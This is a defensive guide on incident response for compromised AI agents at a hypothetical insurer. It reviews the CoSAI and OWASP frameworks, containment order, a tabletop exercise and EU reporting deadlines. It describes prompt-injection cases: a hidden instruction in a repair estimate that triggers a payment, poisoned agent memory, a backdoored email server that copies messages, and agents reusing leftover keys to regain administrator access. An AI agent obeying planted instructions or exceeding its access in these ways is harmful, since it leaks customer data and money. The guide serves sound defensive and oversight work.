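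In the criminal attacks, agents cut the time between entry and final damage from days to a few hours. Victims that had repaired only part of the damage suffered another, larger attack within days. Similarly, agents in a new test inside OpenAI on 19 July found keys that earlier agents had left in the package server's storage and used them to regain administrator access. As with Drift's tokens, the safe course is to replace every credential the intruder could have reached.

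Since the first warning may come from outside, the insurer should publish a security contact and have someone check it at weekends. Anthropic was still trying to reach one of its three victims when it published its July report. Whoever receives a warning should confirm it through a phone number or address on the provider's own website, because attackers can use fake breach notices to trick staff into handing over passwords.

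## Writing an incident response plan for agents: the CoSAI framework

The organisations in CERT-In's advisory learned of the intrusions only when someone else told them. A company in that position has little time to work out who may stop an agent, what to disconnect first and which records to save, so it should settle these questions beforehand in a written plan. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is a template for such plans, edited by staff from companies including Cisco, IBM and Microsoft. CoSAI adapted the usual stages of incident response to AI systems, but left readers to work out most of how to coordinate several suppliers.

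### Where an ordinary plan fails

Under an ordinary incident response plan, responders find the account an intruder is using and disable it. An agent that obeys a planted instruction acts through its own account. At the insurer, that account also handles every genuine claim, so disabling it would stop those claims too. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli et al., 2026) points out that when a chatbot reveals another customer's data, only a successful request is visible on the network. The paper advises responders to find out what the compromised session could reach as well as what the attacker used it to do.

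Engineers usually confirm the cause of a fault by repeating the input that triggered it, but this is less reliable with agents. Microsoft notes that a model that produces harmful output today may respond differently to the same prompt tomorrow. If a hidden instruction misled the claims agent one time in ten, a single rerun would miss the fault 90% of the time, and it would take 29 reruns to bring that chance below 5%. Investigators therefore have to reconstruct events from logs, and one clean rerun is not enough to clear a suspect document.

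Restarting a program often removes a fault, but an agent's poisoned memory survives a restart. If staff wipe the memory, they also destroy the evidence of what the attacker planted.

Suppliers hold much of the other evidence, including the email provider's delivery log and the connector supplier's record of which programs used the token. The framework recommends keeping a copy of the model's weights, but customers of a hosted model cannot do this.

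### Phases, roles and levels of autonomy

The framework's workflow has four phases. In preparation, the organisation lists its AI systems, sets up logging and chooses its response team. During detection and analysis, responders confirm the incident, classify it and estimate who is affected. In the third phase, they contain the problem, remove its cause and restore the service in stages. In the fourth, they review the incident within one to two weeks of resolving it.

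How to contain an incident depends on how the system works. The framework suggests resetting memory if the system has it, quarantining the source if the system retrieves documents, and disabling tools if the system is an agent. The insurer's claims agent has memory, retrieves documents and uses tools, so its plan needs all three measures and the order in which to take them.

In a sample table of roles, an *incident commander* is accountable for declaring an incident and for taking a model offline. An AI engineer carries out both decisions, and the commander consults legal staff before a model goes offline. Consulting them first suits a decision to withdraw a model for a week but is too slow for a leak, so the insurer should let the engineer pause the agent first and consult legal staff afterwards.

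The table has no column for suppliers. Elsewhere, the Coalition for Secure AI divides duties between *providers*, who build or host models and agents, and *consumers*, who control prompts, filter content and detect incidents. It also wants contracts to define each supplier's part in a response, but gives no procedure for an incident that involves several suppliers.

In announcing the framework, the Coalition for Secure AI (2025) described four levels of autonomy:

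- assistants that only seem autonomous
- agents that observe independently but act under human direction
- agents that work independently but seek approval for critical decisions
- agents that need no human supervision.

The framework does not tie its steps to these levels. RockCyber's *AI Incident Response Playbook* (2026), from a security consultancy, suggests doing so during triage, because an agent's autonomy determines how fast the harm grows. The insurer should assign a level to each capability, since its claims agent needs approval to pay £1,640 but not to pay £900.

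The announcement also lists four kinds of records to collect before any incident: prompts, model activity, tool executions and changes to memory. Investigators also need the model's original output, because they may not be able to reproduce it. RockCyber warns that the next request can overwrite some of this evidence, such as the documents the agent retrieved.

### One playbook from start to finish

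The framework includes six sample playbooks in CACAO, a standard format for response procedures that software can read. A program can carry out some steps itself and hand others to a person. The sample for prompt injection works like this:

1. **Scan.** A filter compares users' input, retrieved documents and the agent's configuration with known attack templates.
2. **Decide whether there is an injection.** If the filter finds none, the playbook ends.
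3. **Respond according to the source.** If a user typed the injection, suspend the session and have a person review the prompt history. If it came from retrieved content, filter, re-rank or remove that content. If it is in the agent's configuration, take the agent offline and start a security review.
4. **Alert the security team**, attaching the trace of what happened.
5. **Record the incident** and end.

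Suppose the agent reads a repair estimate containing a hidden instruction to pay £900, ten minutes before the filter is updated to recognise the wording. The estimate counts as retrieved content, so the playbook removes it, alerts the security team and ends. It has no steps for pausing the agent, trying to stop the payment, checking whether the agent wrote a note in memory, saving evidence or calling a supplier.

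The framework's playbook for memory attacks is better in this respect. It isolates the agent's session and sends analysts a snapshot of the memory before anyone deletes an entry. CACAO lets one playbook start another, so the insurer could run the memory playbook whenever the first one finds an injection.

The samples also need technical repairs. Five of the six use a "decision" step and an "incident-response" playbook type, neither of which is in the framework's lists of CACAO types. Software that follows the CACAO standard strictly may reject them. The insurer should rewrite the decisions as the standard's "if" and "switch" steps, then test the revised playbooks on invented claims.

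### What the OWASP guides add

The *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) from OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes free security guidance, pays more attention to suppliers and has separate chapters on supply-chain attacks and attacks on outside model providers. If a model provider is compromised, the customer should revoke its keys, suspend requests and recheck every output from the affected period, perhaps with another provider's model. Before reconnecting a repaired component, the customer should get a written closure statement from the supplier and verify the new version itself.

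Some of the guide's steps are too slow or come too late for an agent. For example, the guide suggests cutting off a hosted model by commenting out the code that connects to it, which means editing and redeploying the application. Meghnagi and colleagues want responders to be able to revoke access to one connector within minutes, without redeploying anything. The supply-chain chapter lists evidence preservation under post-incident activity, after containment and recovery.

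The containment steps in the supply-chain chapter also assume that responders already know which model or package is faulty. At the insurer, a wrong payment could be caused by the PDF skill, the gateway, either model or the garage's agent, and responders would first have to find out which.

OWASP's project on agent skills has its own response playbook, which was still at version 0.0.0 in March 2026. According to RockCyber, the playbook allows one hour to respond to active exploitation, four hours for a confirmed malicious skill, one business day for a medium-level finding and a week for a low one. It separates the deployer's response team from the platform operators who remove malicious skills.

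Four hours is too long for a skill that is already installed, because skills run with the host agent's full privileges, as OWASP (2026) itself warns. Removing a skill from a marketplace also leaves installed copies running, as happened with postmark-mcp. The deployer has to remove those copies and warn every other supplier whose keys the skill could have read, a step that RockCyber's description omits.

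### Severity levels, owners and authority

OWASP scores several kinds of impact from 1 to 4, and the highest score sets the severity of the whole incident. An attack that causes no downtime but exposes customers' medical notes is therefore critical. Meghnagi and colleagues would also count what the agent could have reached. The insurer could combine the two ideas as follows:

| Level | Example | Containment | Who takes part |
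|---|---|---|---|
| 4, critical | Customer data or money has left, or a stranger may hold a token that could take it | Starts at once and finishes within 15 minutes | Incident commander, capability owner, legal team and an executive |
| 3, high | An agent followed a planted instruction, but a fixed limit blocked the result | Within 30 minutes | Incident commander and capability owner |
| 2, medium | An agent overstepped its task, and staff can undo the effect | The same working day | Capability owner |
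| 1, low | A filter removed a planted instruction before the agent read it | None | Staff at the weekly review |

The 15 minutes match OWASP's sample target for critical incidents. If the engineer on duty cannot tell which level applies, they should use the higher one until someone has evidence for the lower one.

Each capability needs an owner and a deputy, with phone numbers that work at weekends. The insurer's list gives their job titles, but the real plan should give their names.

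| Capability | Owner | How to cut it off | Whom to call outside | Manual fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Platform engineer | Cancel its keys at both model providers | Both providers and the project's security contact | Handlers process claims without the agent |
| PDF skill | Document engineer | Freeze its container | The publisher and the marketplace | Staff read the estimates |
| Database connector | Database administrator | Cancel its token at the database | The supplier's 24-hour security line | Staff look up policies directly |
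| Email server | Messaging engineer | Cancel its key at the email provider | The email provider, then the developer | Staff write from their own accounts |
| Payment tool | Finance manager | Suspend its key at the payment company | The payment company's fraud desk | Two employees approve each bank transfer |
| Repair firm's agent | Claims manager | Reject its messages | The firm's named employee | Telephone |
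| Agent's memory | Harness engineer | Make it read-only | Nobody | Handlers use the claim file |

Any engineer or claims supervisor on duty should have authority to pause an agent or revoke its tokens without asking anyone because, as RockCyber puts it, "A containment step you have not been authorized to take is a meeting." Restarting the agent should require approval from both the incident commander and the capability's owner.

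RockCyber also cites research suggesting that a fully automated response needs about 99% confidence, because a mistake could disable a critical system. That standard is sensible for deleting data or permanently withdrawing an agent, but a pause needs much less confidence because staff can reverse it. At 200 claims per eight-hour day, an unnecessary half-hour pause delays about 12 claims.

The insurer should keep the plan somewhere that does not depend on the gateway or company email. OWASP recommends a second communication channel outside the organisation's own systems. If staff use a messaging app, they must turn off disappearing messages to keep a record of their decisions.

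### The order of containment

For a critical incident, the insurer should take these steps in order:

1. **Pause the agent's actions.** Freeze the agent instead of shutting it down, so that its current context stays available.
2. **Revoke its tokens** at the systems that accept them. A paused agent does not stop a thief who has copied its token.
3. **Block outbound traffic** from the harness and tool servers. Malware may still hold data that it has collected but not yet sent.
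4. **Save memory and logs.** Copy the agent's memory, system prompt, current context and tool-server containers. Download suppliers' logs and ask each supplier in writing to preserve the rest.
5. **Isolate the provider.** Close its remaining connections, stop its updates and look for other systems that use its product.

The Coalition for Secure AI advises making forensic copies before containment. That would be the wrong order for a leak, because the Cloudflare thief exported the support cases in about three minutes. The first three steps destroy little evidence if staff freeze programs and cancel tokens without deleting anything. Staff should finish step 4 before they reset memory, reinstall software or close a supplier account. Closing the account sooner might delete the supplier's logs or lock the insurer out of them.

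Responders can do some steps at the same time. For example, one person can start saving logs while another revokes tokens. They should also check that revoking the agent's token does not cancel the separate login they need to download the supplier's records.

### An exercise against the clock

The framework recommends a discussion exercise every quarter. In one of these, the insurer could rehearse a failure of its email tool server. In the scenario, a reviewer has approved a new version without noticing a line of code that stays inactive until a set date. At 09:00 on a Friday, the server begins to copy every message to an unknown address. The claims agent sends about 25 emails an hour.

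| Time | Decision | Who decides | What would destroy evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16:10 | The daily log comparison shows two recipients where the agent requested one. Pause the agent | Engineer on duty | Restarting the server to see whether the copying stops |
| 16:13 | Cancel the server's key at the email provider | Engineer on duty | Deleting the email account and its delivery log |
| 16:16 | Block the server's traffic and freeze its container | Engineer on duty | Installing the old version over the suspect one |
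| 16:20 | Confirm that the copies contain customers' details, declare a critical incident and write down the time | Incident commander | Recording decisions in a chat that deletes them |
| 16:25 | Save the container, package, agent's memory and logs, and ask the email provider to preserve its records | Email owner | Clearing the memory, or letting old logs expire on schedule |
| 16:50 | Ban the package on every system, then report it to the registry and the developer | Email owner and incident commander | Contacting the developer before saving the package |
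| 17:15 | Have staff send urgent messages from their own accounts | Claims manager | Reviving the suspect server for "just a few" emails |
| 18:00 | Decide which regulators and customers to tell | Legal team | Deleting the copied messages before listing whom they concern |

The email provider's key matters most here because the copied emails, like those from postmark-mcp, leave through a connection the server is allowed to use. Saving the package before calling the developer also matters, because the developer can delete it from the registry.

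Containment takes six minutes, but by 16:10 the server has copied about 180 messages. If the log comparison ran every hour, the total would be about 25. That change would help the insurer far more than training its engineers to finish containment in four minutes.

The person running the exercise should add complications. The email owner could be on holiday, or the developer could reply at 17:00 that the address was for debugging and offer a corrected version. The incident commander should refuse the corrected version that evening, because nobody at the insurer authorised the copying.

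Investigators then work out what the server could access. If its container held only the email key, the insurer does not need to replace the database or payment tokens. It must still search the copied messages for passwords, bank details and login links, which the recipient could use even though the key no longer works.

### Tests before restart

OWASP and Meghnagi and colleagues both recommend testing a repaired system against attacks as well as ordinary tasks, since a repair can change how an AI system behaves elsewhere. The insurer's list for the email server could be:

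- **Credentials.** Try the old key and confirm that the email provider rejects it.
- **Software.** Compare the replacement's hash with the approved version. Run it with invented messages and the computer's clock set months ahead, which would expose another line with a delayed start.
- **Memory.** Restore a copy from before 09:00, then review each later note before adding it back.
- **Behaviour.** Repeat the planted attacks. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that appears once in 100 attempts, staff need about 300 runs.
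- **Ordinary work.** Process a day's invented claims and compare the results with those from before the incident.

The framework recommends restoring service in phases with closer monitoring. The insurer could restart one copy of the agent, have a person approve every email for a day, and then add the other copies. If the cause is still unknown, the insurer should restart the agent with the email tool off.

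### Reporting deadlines in the EU

Legal deadlines apply during the response. The framework lists the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity and DORA as laws with strict timelines, but does not specify how many hours each allows.

| Law | Who reports | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The organisation that decides how and why to use the personal data | Becoming aware of a personal data breach | 72 hours to tell the regulator, unless a risk to people is unlikely |
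| NIS2 | Essential and important organisations in listed sectors | Becoming aware of a significant incident | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report one month after that notice |
| DORA | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Becoming aware of an incident, then classifying it as major | First notice within 4 hours of classification and normally 24 hours of awareness; next report 72 hours after the first notice; final report a month after that |
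| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Becoming aware of a serious incident | As soon as a link to the system is established or reasonably likely, and within 15 days; 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

Under the GDPR, the organisation must also tell the people affected without undue delay if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. The European data protection authorities treat an organisation as aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. In the exercise, the organisation reaches that point at 16:20 on Friday, so the report is due by 16:20 on Monday. The United Kingdom's version of the GDPR has the same 72-hour limit. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the EU limit to 96 hours, but the incident response plan should say 72 hours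 unless the legal team confirms a change has taken effect.

DORA would apply to the insurer's EU subsidiary if the incident affected it. If the subsidiary classified the incident as major at 18:00 on Friday, it would have to send its supervisor a first notice by 22:00. Malicious access that may lead to data loss can make an incident major even if it affects few customers, so an incident involving 180 messages could still qualify. NIS2 does not list insurance as a sector, but it covers many of the cloud and managed-service companies that supply insurers.

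The AI Act's requirements are less urgent for now. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Act's high-risk list includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance, which the car-repair agent does not do. A company that uses another firm's high-risk system will have to tell that firm immediately about a serious incident, so the plan should already include the right contact.

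### Contract terms that make the deadlines possible

The GDPR requires a supplier that processes data for the insurer to report a breach "without undue delay", which leaves room for days of argument. The insurer's contracts should therefore state a number of hours. They should require each supplier to:

- telephone the insurer's duty number within four hours of suspecting an incident that involves its data or tokens, even if the cause is unknown
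- identify the tokens, records and dates that may be affected, and correct that list as the investigation continues
- preserve relevant logs on request and deliver them within 24 hours
- impose the same duties on subcontractors
- let the insurer share the findings with regulators, customers and other affected suppliers.

The last term matters when two suppliers each hold part of the evidence, because a confidentiality clause could prevent the insurer from showing one supplier's logs to the other. The contract should also specify who answers the supplier's security line at night, and the insurer should call that number during an exercise.

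An independent developer or open-source project is unlikely to sign any of this, so for the email server and gateway, the insurer has to rely on its own logs, records from the email and model providers, and its ability to switch either one off.

### How many organisations are prepared

Meghnagi and colleagues write that very few organisations have a documented response to an AI-specific incident, but they do not give a figure. They cite a 2026 survey by their employer, Deloitte, which sells advice on AI governance. In that survey, 74% of organisations expected to use agents at least moderately by 2027, and 21% said they had mature governance for them. Meghnagi and colleagues do not report the sample size.

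The 21% figure does not measure how many organisations have tested a response plan. A company could have a governance committee, an approved policy and a complete inventory without ever trying to revoke an agent's token. A useful survey would ask when staff last tested their plan, whether suppliers took part and how long it took to stop the agent. The insurer can report the same information to its board every quarter, along with the problems the last test exposed and who is fixing each one.
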